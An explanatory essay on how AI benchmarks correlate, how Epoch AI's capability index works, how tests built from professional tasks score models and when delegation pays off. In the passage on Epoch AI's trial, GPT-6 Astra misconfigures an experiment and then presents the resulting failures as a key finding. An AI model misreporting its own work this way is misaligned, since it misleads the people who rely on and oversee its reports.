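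In 1904 Charles Spearman observed that people's scores on very different mental tests were positively correlated, and proposed that one general intelligence, *g*, explained the correlation. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) reports that a single factor typically accounts for 40% to 60% of the variation in people's test scores, and that *g* strongly predicts job performance. Psychologists still disagree about whether *g* is a real cause or only a convenient summary of many overlapping skills. The link with job performance doesn't depend on the answer, because researchers found it by comparing test scores with people's results at work.

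Similarly, AI models that rank high on one benchmark tend to rank high on others. Epoch AI calculated rank correlations between benchmarks that had at least five models in common, and the median was 0.73. It was 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category, such as two mathematics tests, and 0.68 for benchmarks in different categories, such as mathematics and coding. A model's rank on one benchmark is therefore typically almost as good a guide to its rank in a different category as to its rank in the same category.

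### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI uses this agreement to combine many benchmarks into one number for each model, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, describe the method, which resembles the item response theory that Land and Bikel used to find wrong answer keys. It assumes that

score = σ(*α*(*C* − *D*))

where *C* is the model's capability, *D* is the benchmark's difficulty, and *α* is a slope that describes how sharply scores on the benchmark rise with capability. The function σ(*x*) = 1/(1 + *e*⁻ˣ) is an S-shaped curve that keeps the score between 0% and 100%.

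On a benchmark with a slope of 2, a model scores 50% when its capability equals the benchmark's difficulty. A model half a unit more capable scores 73%, and two further half-unit steps bring the score to 88% and then 95%. Equal gains in capability add fewer points as a benchmark approaches saturation.

Only the scores are known at the start, so a computer searches for the values of *C*, *D* and *α* that bring the predicted scores as close as possible to the real ones. Ho and colleagues used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of all possible pairings. The method works despite the gaps because two models with no benchmark in common, such as an old one and a new one, can be compared through a third model that shares a benchmark with each. The zero point and the unit of the scale are arbitrary, so Epoch AI sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

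Ho and colleagues acknowledge that no single number can fully describe a model, and say they chose one for simplicity. It predicts scores fairly well, accounting for an average of 81% of the variation on benchmarks with more than 40 scores.

They also used the capability estimates to predict METR's time horizons, which are based on tasks that resemble real work more than most exam questions do. They fitted the relationship on about 60% of the models and tested it on the rest. In the test, the estimates accounted for 85% of the variation in time horizons (on a logarithmic scale), compared with 75% for GPQA Diamond alone and 62% for the median single benchmark. Predictions from SWE-bench Verified alone were less accurate than assigning every model the average time horizon. FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, accounted for 97%, but only about ten models had both a FrontierMath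 score and a time horizon.

An index probably predicts better than most single benchmarks because faults that affect only one test, such as a few wrong answers in the key or leaked questions, partly average out, though faults common to many tests do not. Epoch AI warns that developers can train for popular benchmarks, which would inflate their models' index scores, and sees some evidence that the makers of open-weight models (models anyone can download) do this more aggressively. To limit the effect of selective reporting, Epoch AI runs some tests itself and collects scores from independent leaderboards.

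### Correlation over time and at a single date

Scores on different tests can correlate strongly without any shared ability if they all rise over time. Suppose two developers each release a model every year. In the first year, one model scores 25% in law and 15% in chemistry, and the other scores 15% in law and 25% in chemistry. Both developers then improve by 30 points a year in each subject. After three years, the six models' law and chemistry scores have a correlation of 0.92, even though the model that is better at law is worse at chemistry every year.

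The high correlation between law and chemistry scores can help someone predict whether next year's models will be better at chemistry, provided that developers keep working on both subjects. But it would mislead a buyer who used this year's law scores to choose a model for chemistry, because scores in both subjects can rise together over the years even if the models now on sale rank differently in each.

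Epoch AI warns that its own correlations may be high partly because the models differ so much in ability. METR's time horizons, for example, cover models from GPT-2 XL (2019) to Claude Opus 4.5 (2025), and almost any test would put models that far apart in the same order.

Krakauer tried to remove the effect of time from the scores of 19 models that had all taken the same five benchmarks: MMLU, GSM8K, GPQA Diamond, MATH (competition mathematics problems) and HumanEval (short programming problems). A single factor accounted for 90% of the variation in the original scores. Krakauer then fitted a straight line to each benchmark's scores by model release date, and kept only how far each model scored above or below it. The average correlation between benchmarks fell from 0.82 to 0.71, and the factor's share fell to 77%.

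The general rise in scores over time therefore explains only a small part of the correlation between these five tests. A model that beat its contemporaries on one test usually beat them on the others, although the correlation was weaker for some pairs, such as GSM8K and GPQA Diamond (0.47). But none of the five tests requires an agent to carry out a long task, so the result is only weak evidence about whether models with higher exam scores also do better at agentic work.

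The agreement may also be weakening. When Krakauer analysed four of the benchmarks separately by period, the main factor's share was 92% among eight models from March 2023 to March 2024, 80% among seven from the next six months, and 64% among four released after that. Krakauer suggests that models began to specialise when developers introduced reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, but acknowledges that four models are too few to show this. Saturation could also have lowered the correlations, because small differences near the top of a test are mostly noise.

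### Correlation among models of different sizes

Models from the same month can differ greatly in size, and large models tend to do better at nearly everything. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2025), a master's thesis at Oxford, examined how much of the agreement between tests comes from size. Across 4,395 openly available models, the average rank correlation between 19 parts of BIG-Bench Hard, whose multiple-choice tasks range from logic puzzles to spotting sarcasm, was 0.64. Kearns then predicted each model's scores from its number of parameters (the values a model adjusts during training) and compared only the differences between predicted and real scores. The average correlation fell to 0.48. Size therefore accounts for some of the agreement, but models that do better than expected for their size on one task still tend to do so on others.

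Kearns also tested whether the apparent general ability just reflects model size. A standard factor analysis produced one dominant factor, which accounted for 72% of the variation the tasks shared and tended to rise with size. Kearns's own method lets size influence several abilities and relates each ability to scores through an S-shaped curve instead of a straight line. It produced two large factors, which accounted for 41% and 36% of the shared variation, and a smaller one, which accounted for 14%.

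Kearns concludes that the dominant factor was a proxy for size. The results don't clearly support this, because a version with the curve but no allowance for size gave almost the same split (41%, 37% and 14%). The curve, rather than the allowance for size, seems to have broken up the dominant factor.

The thesis's prediction test is better evidence for shared ability. Kearns set aside one task at a time, estimated the models' abilities from the other 18, and used the weakest 80% of models on the missing task to predict the scores of the strongest 20%. On all 19 tasks, these predictions were more accurate than predictions from model size alone. Kearns's method also had a lower average error than an earlier method of estimating abilities (1.16 against 1.47), but the difference was not statistically significant.

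So performance on some tasks helps predict performance on a task left out of the estimate. However, the tasks were all multiple-choice questions from one collection, and processing a company's invoices has much less in common with solving a logic puzzle than solving another logic puzzle does. The sample is also less varied than its size suggests, because the leaderboard it came from covers only 64 model designs.

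### One ability or many trained together

Even a strong correlation among models of the same date and size would not show why their scores rise together. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* describes two possibilities. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability governs performance on tasks that look unrelated, so improving that ability makes a model better at all of them. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, and models improve at all of them because developers work on each one to meet customer demand.

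Benchmark scores would look much the same in a deep world and a contingent one, but gains would transfer differently. In a deep world, a gain on BrowseComp would suggest improvement even at work that nobody has tested, whereas in a contingent world it would suggest improvement only at work that developers have also trained for. An accountancy firm might see little difference between the two worlds, because developers have a strong incentive to train models in bookkeeping. A workshop that restores church organs would have less reason to expect an improvement in a contingent world.

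Epoch AI found some evidence for the contingent view. In its data, the largest factor accounted for about half of the variation in scores, much less than in Krakauer's five tests. This is probably in part because Epoch AI's benchmarks are more varied. A second, much smaller factor was borderline statistically significant. Models scored high on it if they were good at agent tasks but relatively poor at vision and advanced mathematics, and the five highest were all versions of Claude. Anthropic had concentrated on agentic coding, and this had not also made its models exceptional at advanced mathematics.

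That profile has since changed. In OpenAI's September 2026 table, Claude Fable 5.1 scored 87.8% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, ahead of GPT-5.6 Sol at 83.0%. The scores alone don't show whether Anthropic started to train harder for mathematics, as the contingent view would suggest, or whether a general improvement raised mathematics along with everything else.

Researchers also disagree on the number of factors, with different teams finding one, two or three. According to the *ADELE technical blog*, from a project on AI evaluation, this is mainly because the models change over time and the benchmarks cover too few kinds of task.

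### How the leading models differ

A general factor is much more useful for telling strong models from weak ones than for choosing among the best. On 1 September 2026, Epoch AI's index stood at 162.5 for Claude Fable 5, 161.7 for GPT-5.5 Pro, 161.6 for Claude Opus 5 and 161.1 for GPT-5.6 Sol. That 1.4-point range equals about five weeks of progress at the frontier's recent pace of 14 points a year. Each figure has a 90% interval about six points wide, so the index can't reliably rank these models.

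Models with similar overall scores can also have different strengths. Epoch AI publishes separate indices for mathematics, software and cybersecurity, on the same scale as its general index. A model that scores 160 in mathematics but 155 on the general index does as well on mathematics benchmarks as Epoch AI would expect from a model with a general index of 160, but less well on other benchmarks.

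Such figures are comparable only if they come from the same release of the index. Epoch AI fits all the models and benchmarks together, so new results can change the figure for an old model that nobody has retested. On the public scale, the 2025 estimates by Ho and colleagues would put Claude Opus 4 at about 140.7, compared with 143.0 in Epoch AI's September 2026 data. That difference of about 2.3 points is larger than the range among the four leading models, though different effort settings may account for part of it.

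Scores on individual benchmarks show how much the leading models differ. The table gives some of the results OpenAI published in September 2026, as percentages, with the models ordered by AutomationBench score. DeepSWE is a coding benchmark.

| Model | AutomationBench | Terminal-Bench Science | DeepSWE | Humanity's Last Exam |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 41.4 | 64.6 | 74.1 | 57.2 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 31.4 | 52.6 | 67.4 | 65.0 |
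| Claude Opus 5 | 26.9 | 30.0 | 73.7 | 63.6 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 18.1 | 22.4 | 72.7 | – |
| Claude Fable 5 | 17.4 | 21.4 | 69.9 | 63.8 |

Fable 5.1 beats Astra by 7.8 points on Humanity's Last Exam but trails it by 10 points on AutomationBench. Among the four models with scores on both tests, the rank correlation is −0.4. Four models are far too few to show that models with higher exam scores tend to be worse at office automation, but a buyer who ranked these four by exam score would have put the best one for automation last.

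All five models rank in the same order on AutomationBench and Terminal-Bench Science, even though the first tests business workflows and the second scientific work. Both require an agent to complete tasks with software, which may affect the ranking more than the subject does. But rankings on agent tests don't always match. Fable 5.1 comes second on both of these tests and last on DeepSWE, where the five scores are close together.

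Astra and Sol are 23.3 points apart on AutomationBench but only 1.1 points apart on BrowseComp, which is close to saturation. The equation behind Epoch AI's index gives a rough estimate of how much saturation contributes to this contrast. If both benchmarks had the same slope and measured the same ability, Astra's lead on AutomationBench would correspond to a BrowseComp score of 96.8% for Astra. Saturation therefore explains much, but not all, of the contrast. The rest may be due to wrong answer keys on BrowseComp holding Astra's score down, or to the two tests measuring partly different abilities.

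The size of the AutomationBench gap is uncertain, because how far two benchmarks disagree can depend on who runs them. Artificial Analysis (2026) runs its own version of AutomationBench, on which Astra scored 69% and Sol 60%. By the same calculation, that lead would correspond to 93.3% on BrowseComp, much closer to Astra's actual score.

### When the buyer has a different mix of tasks

An average score depends on both the model and the benchmark's mix of tasks. In *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026), the economist Joshua Gans studies what happens when a user's mix differs from the benchmark's. He starts from the fact that a model can be excellent at one task and confidently wrong on another that looks similar. Users usually see only an average, but they need to know how reliable the model is on the task in front of them.

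Suppose an accountancy firm is choosing between two models. Model A scores 90% on questions about tax rules and 50% on reconciling ledgers. Model B scores 70% and 75%. A benchmark is 80% tax questions and 20% ledger reconciliation, while the firm's work is 20% tax questions and 80% ledger reconciliation.

| | Tax questions | Ledgers | Benchmark average | Average at the firm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
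| Model A | 90 | 50 | 82 | 58 |
| Model B | 70 | 75 | 71 | 74 |

A leads by 11 points on the benchmark, but B leads by 16 at the firm. Every score in the table is correct, and none is the result of cheating. A is the better choice for the firm only if tax questions make up more than five ninths of its work.

The mix also affects how much of an improvement carries over. If A's score on tax questions rises from 90% to 95%, the benchmark average rises by four points but the firm's average rises by only one. A five-point improvement on ledgers would raise the benchmark average by one point and the firm's by four.

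In a revised version of the paper, *Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026), Gans states that a model does worse in use than on the benchmark exactly when the organisation's most frequent tasks are those the model handles worst. This is true of A, whose error rate rises from 18% on the benchmark to 42% at the firm. B's error rate falls from 29% to 26%, so a benchmark can also understate how well a model will do in use.

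Gans uses a bridge to illustrate how an average can hide weak spots. The bridge has equal numbers of short, two-metre spans and dangerous, eight-metre ones. The average span is five metres, but a walker spends 80% of the distance on the long spans, so the average weighted by distance is 6.8 metres. Doubling the number of pylons shortens the spans to one and four metres. The whole bridge is then better, but the walker still spends 80% of the distance on its weakest parts. Similarly, a model can improve on every kind of task and still surprise its users with failures.

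The comparison assumes that people's tasks are spread evenly across the range of possible tasks. But developers have good reason to train models on the tasks that customers bring most often. A firm with common tasks may therefore spend most of its time on tasks close to those the models were trained on. The revised paper's condition doesn't require this assumption, because it depends on the organisation's actual mix of tasks.

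Gans wants AI providers to publish scores by task category so that organisations can apply their own weights. In an appendix to *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence*, he suggests estimating the weights from usage logs. A company without logs can at least check how much a model's error rate varies between categories. Model A's average could be badly wrong for a particular firm because its error rates are 10% and 50%, while model B's rates of 30% and 25% are close enough that the average will be about right for almost any firm.

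The accountancy firm can also use the category scores to divide work between the models. If it sends its tax questions to A and its ledgers to B, its average rises to 78%, four points higher than with B alone.

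## Tests made from professional tasks

The accountancy firm would learn more from a test made of accountants' work than from an average score on exams and browsing questions. Since 2025 several organisations have built benchmarks from tasks that people are paid to do. These check shared ability more directly than comparing one exam with another does, because a model that does well on them has at least produced the kind of report, design or analysis that a customer would buy. *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026) compares three of them for Epoch AI: GDPval, APEX-Agents and the Remote Labor Index (RLI).

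### Where the tasks come from

OpenAI designed *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) to cover a wide range of office work. It includes 44 occupations from the nine sectors that each account for more than 5% of US economic output. These are the occupations in each sector that have the highest total earnings and consist mainly of digital tasks. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote 1,320 tasks modelled on their own work. In one task, an account manager at a medical equipment maker must prepare a quote for a prospective client, using a price list and World Health Organization standards that the model must find online.

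The model gets a precise description of the task and, about two thirds of the time, one or more reference files. It returns a finished product such as a spreadsheet, a PDF or a slide deck. Experts in the same occupation compare this with a professional's version, without knowing which is which, and choose the better one or declare a tie. The score is the share of comparisons that the model wins or ties. The blinding was imperfect, since models' output has recognisable traits and Grok's occasionally included its name.

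APEX-Agents comes from Mercor, a company that builds AI tests with working professionals. Investment banking analysts, management consultants and corporate lawyers devised the benchmark's 480 tasks. In one task, the agent has to work out which employees of a food manufacturer are most ready for a digital training programme. It has to find the relevant records in a file system that also contains duplicates, half-finished work and documents from unrelated projects, and cannot use the web. About 90% of the tasks require a written answer rather than a file. An AI grader checks the result against a rubric, a list of facts that a correct answer should contain.

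The RLI uses jobs that clients actually commissioned. The Center for AI Safety and Scale AI, which also organised Humanity's Last Exam, bought samples of past work from freelancers on the hiring platform Upwork and added some projects from elsewhere. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) describes the final set of 240 projects, which had an average price of $633. One project, a 3D model of earbuds with five animations of the product, took its maker 60 hours. Long projects like this raise the average completion time to 29 hours, while the median is 11.5 hours.

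An agent working on an RLI project gets the client's brief and files. Evaluators then compare its work with the freelancer's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept it. Mazeika and colleagues first tried detailed rubrics, but found that work could satisfy every item and still fall below a professional standard, especially in design.

| | GDPval | APEX-Agents | RLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average time for a person | 7 hours | 2 hours | 29 hours |
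| Source of tasks | Experts, from their own work | Experts | Past freelance projects |
| Material the model gets | Only what it needs | Much more than it needs | Only what it needs |
| Grader | Experts in the occupation | AI model with a rubric | People judging as a client would |
| Top score, February 2026 | 74% | 30% | 4% |

### Why the scores were so far apart

Claude Opus 4.6 had the top score on both APEX-Agents and the RLI in February. GPT-5.2 Pro had the top score on GDPval, but Opus 4.6 was well ahead of a standard GPT-5.2 in a separate version of GDPval that Artificial Analysis runs. At least at the top, the rankings were similar enough that a buyer would have drawn up much the same shortlist from any of the three tests. But the share of the work that the best model could do ranged from 4% on one test to three quarters on another.

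Differences in task length can't explain this. APEX-Agents has the shortest tasks of the three, yet its top score was less than half of GDPval's. Within GDPval, models did best on tasks that take a professional under two hours, and steadily worse on longer ones. But the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that models succeeded about as often on long RLI projects as on short ones. The models still couldn't transcribe music, which a skilled person can do quickly, but they finished in minutes some digital art and coding work that would take a person hours.

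The kind of output matters more. Most GDPval tasks involve research and writing and end in an ordinary office document. The RLI excludes work that evaluators could not inspect in a web browser, such as back-end programming, and work that requires talking to other people. The remaining tasks are mostly design, video, audio and 3D modelling, at which models were much weaker than at text.

Agents on the RLI also had limited time and poor tools at first: one hour per project and a computer with little of the relevant software. Some used a Linux desktop, which does not run Photoshop, so they had to use a free substitute. Brand and Burnham suspect that weak elicitation lowered scores on APEX-Agents too. Its scaffold offers 79 tools, many of which repackage programming libraries that a model could probably use more easily directly.

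Mercor's task writers also used AI models to make their tasks harder, so the 30% may reflect performance on unusually hard banking work more than on a typical day's work. And the clutter in the file system adds a difficulty that GDPval lacks. Patwardhan and colleagues tested something similar by cutting GDPval's instructions to 42% of their original length, leaving out details such as where in the files to find a figure. GPT-5 did worse, mainly because it struggled to work out the missing context.

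A failure on GDPval is often milder than a failure on the RLI, where a rejected project is one that evaluators think a client would refuse. When other experts reviewed GPT-5's work that had lost its comparison on GDPval, they most often called it acceptable but weaker than the professional's. They rated 29% of it as bad or worse, including 3% as catastrophic, and judged the model's version better in 23% of cases.

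That 23% also shows how much experts disagree about quality. Two GDPval graders reached the same verdict 71% of the time. Mazeika and colleagues report agreement above 94% on the RLI, but graders agree almost automatically when nearly all the work fails. Two graders who each accepted 2.5% of projects at random would agree 95% of the time.

### Scores since February

The RLI's top score has risen quickly. When the benchmark came out in October 2025, the best agent completed 2.5% of projects acceptably. In July 2026 the Center for AI Safety reported 15.8% for Claude Fable 5, 8.3% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 6.3% for GPT-5.5. Early reports put Fable 5 at 16.1%. According to 新智元's *AI打工大排行* (2026), an article in the Chinese technology press, US export controls had interrupted the test after 218 of the 240 projects. Fable 5 would have scored 14.6% if it had failed all the rest, so the interruption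 made little difference.

Some of the rise comes from better elicitation. Agents now have up to 24 hours per project and more than 30 professional applications. A second agent reviews each piece of work as a demanding client would, and the first agent revises it until the reviewer is satisfied or the budget runs out. But Fable 5 and Opus 4.8 both had these advantages, and Fable 5 did almost twice as well. Fable 5 also had a larger budget, $150 per project compared with $50, which reflects its higher prices. The Center for AI Safety says it chose these amounts so that few projects would reach the limit.

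The Center for AI Safety also tried to replace its human evaluators with an AI judge. It tuned the judge on older models until the judge's overall acceptance rate matched the human rate of about 3%. On newer models, however, the judge's acceptance rate was far too high.

| Model | Accepted by people | Accepted by the AI judge |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 6.3% | 17.9% |
| Opus 4.8 | 8.3% | 18.8% |

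The judge still ranked the models in nearly the right order, with a rank correlation of 0.90. A company that relied on it would have picked the right model but accepted a lot of bad work, since people had rejected more than half of the Opus 4.8 projects that the judge passed. In one project, a client wanted realistic images of a redesigned bathroom. GPT-5.5 supplied a good-looking picture from an image generator, but the 3D model it was supposed to show was crude and misshapen. A judge can discover this only by opening the 3D file, and current models are still bad at operating the software needed to do that.

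Scores on APEX-Agents have risen even further. Mercor's *APEX Benchmarks* lists 75.5% for Claude Sonnet 5.5, 73.5% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 68.6% for Claude Fable 5.1, each with a margin of about five points. Mercor has updated the test to version 1.1 since February, so part of the increase from 30% may come from changes to the tasks or the scaffold.

One result on that leaderboard fits poorly with the idea of a single general ability. Gemini 3.7 Flash scored 67.8%, less than a point behind Fable 5.1. Yet its successor, Gemini 3.8 Flash, scored 157 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, compared with 166 for Fable 5.1, according to Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*. Nine points is nearly eight months of progress at the recent pace. Given the margins of error, the true gap on APEX-Agents could be several points. Google may also have trained its model on similar tasks, which would be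 easy for any developer because all 480 tasks were public in February.

GDPval's 74% is harder to update. It consists of 60% wins and 14% ties for GPT-5.2 Pro, a model from several generations ago. In the version that Artificial Analysis runs, an AI judge compares models with one another instead of with professionals, so the ratings can show that a new model is better than an old one but not how often either matches a person. GDPval was already the closest of the three to saturation in February.

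Newer tests give the best models more room to improve their scores. SemiAnalysis, a research firm that follows the chip and AI industries, released GDPx on 1 November 2026 with 206 tasks in eleven fields, including chip design, law, cybersecurity and quantitative trading. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) criticise GDPval and Agents' Last Exam, another broad test of agents, for choosing fields by their share of the economy or from the US government's database of occupations. They argue that a test of the best models should concentrate on work valuable enough to justify the price of those models. GDPx therefore leaves out property and government, so it provides little evidence about how well models would do an estate agent's work.

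When GDPx launched, the best model, Opus 5.5, scored 12%. Within the month, GPT-6.2 Astra reached 19.3% and Fable 5.2 reached 16.4%. These two models also led Epoch AI's index at the time, which is some evidence that gains on ordinary benchmarks accompany gains on difficult professional work. Their scores are low partly because the tasks are difficult, but also because both models decline some requests in biology, cybersecurity and AI alignment for safety reasons, and because the graders give no credit for partly correct work in law and finance. Google's Gemini 4 Neon has the best biology score. Kan and colleagues think this is probably because other models refuse more often, but a biology laboratory might still reasonably prefer Neon.

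### What a perfect score would leave undone

Brand and Burnham expect progress on GDPval, APEX-Agents and the RLI to correlate with real usefulness, but they don't think even a perfect score would mean models could take over whole jobs. In all three tests, the model gets a single set of instructions, works alone and produces a single result. It can't ask what the client meant or show anyone a draft.

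The medical equipment test supplies everything needed for the quote at once, including the request, the price list and the requirement to follow the WHO standards, but at work the account manager might have to find out which standards the client cares about, check with a colleague whether a discount is possible, remember that the company no longer ships to that country, and redo the quote when the client changes the order. Patwardhan and colleagues acknowledge most of these limits. They excluded tasks that depend on unwritten knowledge, a company's own software or communication between people.

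These limits matter less for freelance work. A freelancer who designs a ring for a stranger also starts with a brief and a few pictures and knows nothing about the client's other business. An RLI score is therefore easier to interpret as an absolute level of real-world performance than a GDPval score, although most freelancers, unlike the AI systems tested, can ask the client questions.

Some GDPval tasks have also become easier with age. About 5% of the benchmark's tasks assume a date that has passed, such as one that calls for an outlook on the energy market in the first half of 2025. A model with web access can now look up what happened. Even if all these tasks became trivial, scores could rise by only a few points.

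Brand and Burnham compare the three tests to SWE-bench Verified, which covers only a small part of programmers' work. Coding agents have changed how programmers spend the day without replacing them. If models saturated the professional tests, Brand and Burnham would expect a similar change in other office jobs, with people spending less time producing documents and more time deciding what to delegate and checking the results.

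### Epoch AI's trial on its own work

An organisation can restore some of the missing context by testing models on its own work, where it already knows what a good result looks like. In February 2026 Anson Ho, a researcher at Epoch AI, gave the best available agents tasks from his own job. The agents failed all of them, though Ho forecast that this would change by the end of the decade. Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job* proposes repeating such trials regularly, because they avoid some of the bottlenecks that affect ordinary benchmarks.

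In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) reported a larger trial that October. They gave six leading models eleven tasks from five kinds of work: graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on AI data centres, and the design of research projects. Each model had its own workspace, a Google account, and roughly the information a new employee would get. It had one attempt at each task and no human help.

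Hong and colleagues marked the results with rubrics that listed what they would expect of an employee. They would consider it safe to hand over a task only if the model met every item. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra did best, each meeting 65% of the items on average. Hong and colleagues would have rejected or sent back every one of these pieces of work if a colleague had submitted it.

In a pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra had to evaluate other models but set their output limit too low, so 22% of the runs ended without an answer. Astra then presented these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities. Such a report can meet many items on a rubric because it is clear, complete and full of correctly calculated figures, even though its main conclusion is false. Unlike an unfinished report, it might also mislead a busy manager.

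Fable 5.1 had many examples of Epoch AI's house style for graphics, but it crammed so much information into one chart that the point was lost. The designer who did the same task produced a clean, simple graphic. Models could suggest promising research directions but had trouble turning them into feasible experiments. In general, the leading models did well at clearly defined work, such as coding and data analysis, and badly at tasks that required judgement. Open-weight models struggled even with the clearly defined work.

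Hong and colleagues removed one task, producing a basic chart, because Fable 5.1 now gets it right at the first attempt most of the time. Epoch AI has since partly automated that step in its daily work. If the chart had stayed as a twelfth task with full marks and equal weight, the top average would have been about 68% instead of 65%. No task left in the trial was ready to hand over to a model, partly because the one that was ready had been removed.

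Eleven tasks at one research organisation are a small sample, and Epoch AI's standards are probably higher than those of many offices. Allowing only one attempt is also harsh, because a manager would normally tell a new employee that a chart was too crowded and get a better one an hour later. But unlike any of the larger benchmarks, the trial tests the models on work that somebody needed and judges the results by the standard of that person's employer.

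Epoch AI repeated its trial in November with newer models. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, found that none of the six models met the employee standard, including Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, which by then led the Epoch Capabilities Index. A pass-or-fail verdict is a poor measure of progress, because a model could go from meeting 65% of the requirements to meeting 90% and still fail.

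### When delegation begins to pay

A rubric score rises a little each time a model meets one more requirement. The benefit to an employer can stay at zero for much of that rise, because someone has to check the work and may then have to do it again. Patwardhan and colleagues give a formula for the expected time when an expert tries a model once, reviews the result and, if it isn't good enough, does the whole task personally:

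expected time = *M* + *R* + (1 − *w*)*H*

Here *M* is the time the model takes, *R* is the time the expert needs to review its work, *w* is the chance the work is good enough, and *H* is the time the expert would need without the model. On GDPval's public tasks, *H* averaged 404 minutes and *R* averaged 109. The models took only a few minutes, so *M* hardly matters.

Trying the model saves time only if *w* is greater than (*M* + *R*)/*H*, which is about 27%. Patwardhan and colleagues used each model's win rate as an estimate of *w*. GPT-4o won 12.5% of its comparisons, so an expert who tried it on every task would have worked more slowly than one who never used it. o4-mini won 29.1% and would have made little difference to the expert's speed. GPT-5 won 39.0% and would have made the expert about 1.12 times as fast, although it produced its work 90 times as fast as a person could.

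Win rates already measure whole pieces of work. To relate partial credit to them, suppose a report must meet ten requirements and a model has the same probability of meeting each one, independently of the others. The table shows how often the model would meet all ten and how that would affect the expert's time, using GDPval's averages and ignoring the few minutes the model takes.

| Requirements met, on average | Reports that meet all ten | Minutes saved per task |
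|---|---|---|
| 65% | 1% | −104 |
| 80% | 11% | −66 |
| 90% | 35% | 32 |
| 95% | 60% | 133 |
| 99% | 90% | 256 |

An improvement from 65% to 80% would be impressive on a leaderboard but wouldn't help this employer, who would be sensible not to use the model at either level. A further improvement to 95% would turn a loss of an hour into a gain of more than two hours. Hong and colleagues suggest that this kind of threshold may explain why AI's economic effects have lagged behind benchmark scores.

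The table exaggerates because it treats failures as independent. In practice, a model tends to meet every requirement on an easy report and miss several on a hard one. If a model met all ten requirements on 65% of reports and none on the rest, its average would also be 65%, but the employer would gain 154 minutes per task. Hong and colleagues' results are much closer to the table than to this example, because the best models met most of the requirements but produced nothing acceptable.

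The more serious objection is that experts can repair a flawed draft instead of throwing it away. If repair time were proportional to the share of requirements a draft missed, a draft that met 65% of them would take 109 minutes to review and 141 minutes to repair, again saving 154 minutes. Usefulness would then rise smoothly with the score, with no threshold. The right calculation depends on the mistake. A designer can delete half the labels from a crowded chart in a few minutes, but to fix Astra's pilot experiment, someone would have to notice the wrong setting, run the experiment again and rewrite the conclusions.

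Even where a threshold exists, it differs from task to task. An employer may be happy to delegate basic charts this year, data tools next year and the design of experiments some years later. Each change can be sudden for the people who do that task, while the total benefit across a large company rises more gradually. Epoch AI's basic chart is so far a single example of a task that has passed its threshold.

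The RLI shows this effect across many tasks, because its score counts only projects that a client would accept. The best score rose more than sixfold between October 2025 and July 2026, while Epoch AI's index has climbed at a fairly steady rate. One would expect this if models had been improving steadily at work they still failed and then began to meet the client's standard on more projects, though the better tools and longer time limits also contributed.

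Review time limits how much an employer can gain after that. If a model's work were always good enough but an expert still spent 109 minutes checking it, the expert would be at most 3.7 times as fast as before. To gain more, the employer would have to check less, and how much less is safe depends on the harm a mistake would do. The formula leaves this out, as Patwardhan and colleagues point out. An unattractive chart does little harm, but a wrong diagnosis might do so much that a clinic would keep checking every one even if the model were right 99% of the time.

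## Length, reliability and judgement in multi-step work

An expert can check a chart in a few minutes, but much paid work is a long sequence of steps in which one early mistake can spoil the result. Moving a company's payroll to new software might take 50 steps, from exporting the old records to paying the first month's wages. If every step succeeds with the same probability *s*, independently of the others, the chance that all *n* steps succeed is *s*ⁿ.

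| Success per step | 10 steps | 50 steps | 200 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 98% | 82% | 36% | 2% |
| 99% | 90% | 61% | 13% |
| 99.5% | 95% | 78% | 37% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 95% | 82% |

An improvement from 98% to 99% raises the chance of moving the payroll without a mistake from 36% to 61%, though it would look trivial on a leaderboard. Saturated benchmarks are poor at detecting such improvements because a few errors in the answer key can hide them.

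### Errors that an agent can notice

The table is calculated as if every error were final, but agents repair some of their mistakes. If an agent goes wrong on 2% of steps but finds and fixes half of those errors, its effective success rate is 99% per step, and it completes the payroll job 61% of the time. If it fixes nine errors in ten, it completes the job 90% of the time. A new model can therefore make as many errors as the old one and still be far more useful. Models can now complete longer tasks, and METR attributes much of this growth to greater reliability and a better ability to adapt to mistakes. Exam questions with a single short answer hardly test error recovery, because nothing happens after the answer that could reveal a mistake.

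Errors can also make later errors more likely. An agent that misreads a pension rule at step 3 will apply the misreading to every employee. Microsoft's *CORPGEN advances AI agents for real work* describes agents handling several tasks, each with 10 to 30 dependent steps, in one five-hour session. The agents ran out of room for the details of all their active tasks, and the tasks interfered with one another.

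An agent can repair an error only if it gets some sign of it, such as the error message from a failed export. If it uses the wrong pension rate, the payslips look normal and the error goes unnoticed until an employee complains.

### How METR measures the length of a task

METR's time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time, is the best-known measure of how models cope with longer work. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains how it works. For most tasks, METR pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity to do the work, with roughly the same instructions and tools as the agents. It takes the geometric mean of the successful attempts as the task's length. Each agent then attempts each task six times, and METR fits a curve to the results:

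probability of success = σ(*β* log₂(*h*/*t*))

Here *t* is the time a person needs, *h* is the model's 50% horizon, and the slope *β* sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. The function σ is the same S-shaped curve that Epoch AI uses for its index.

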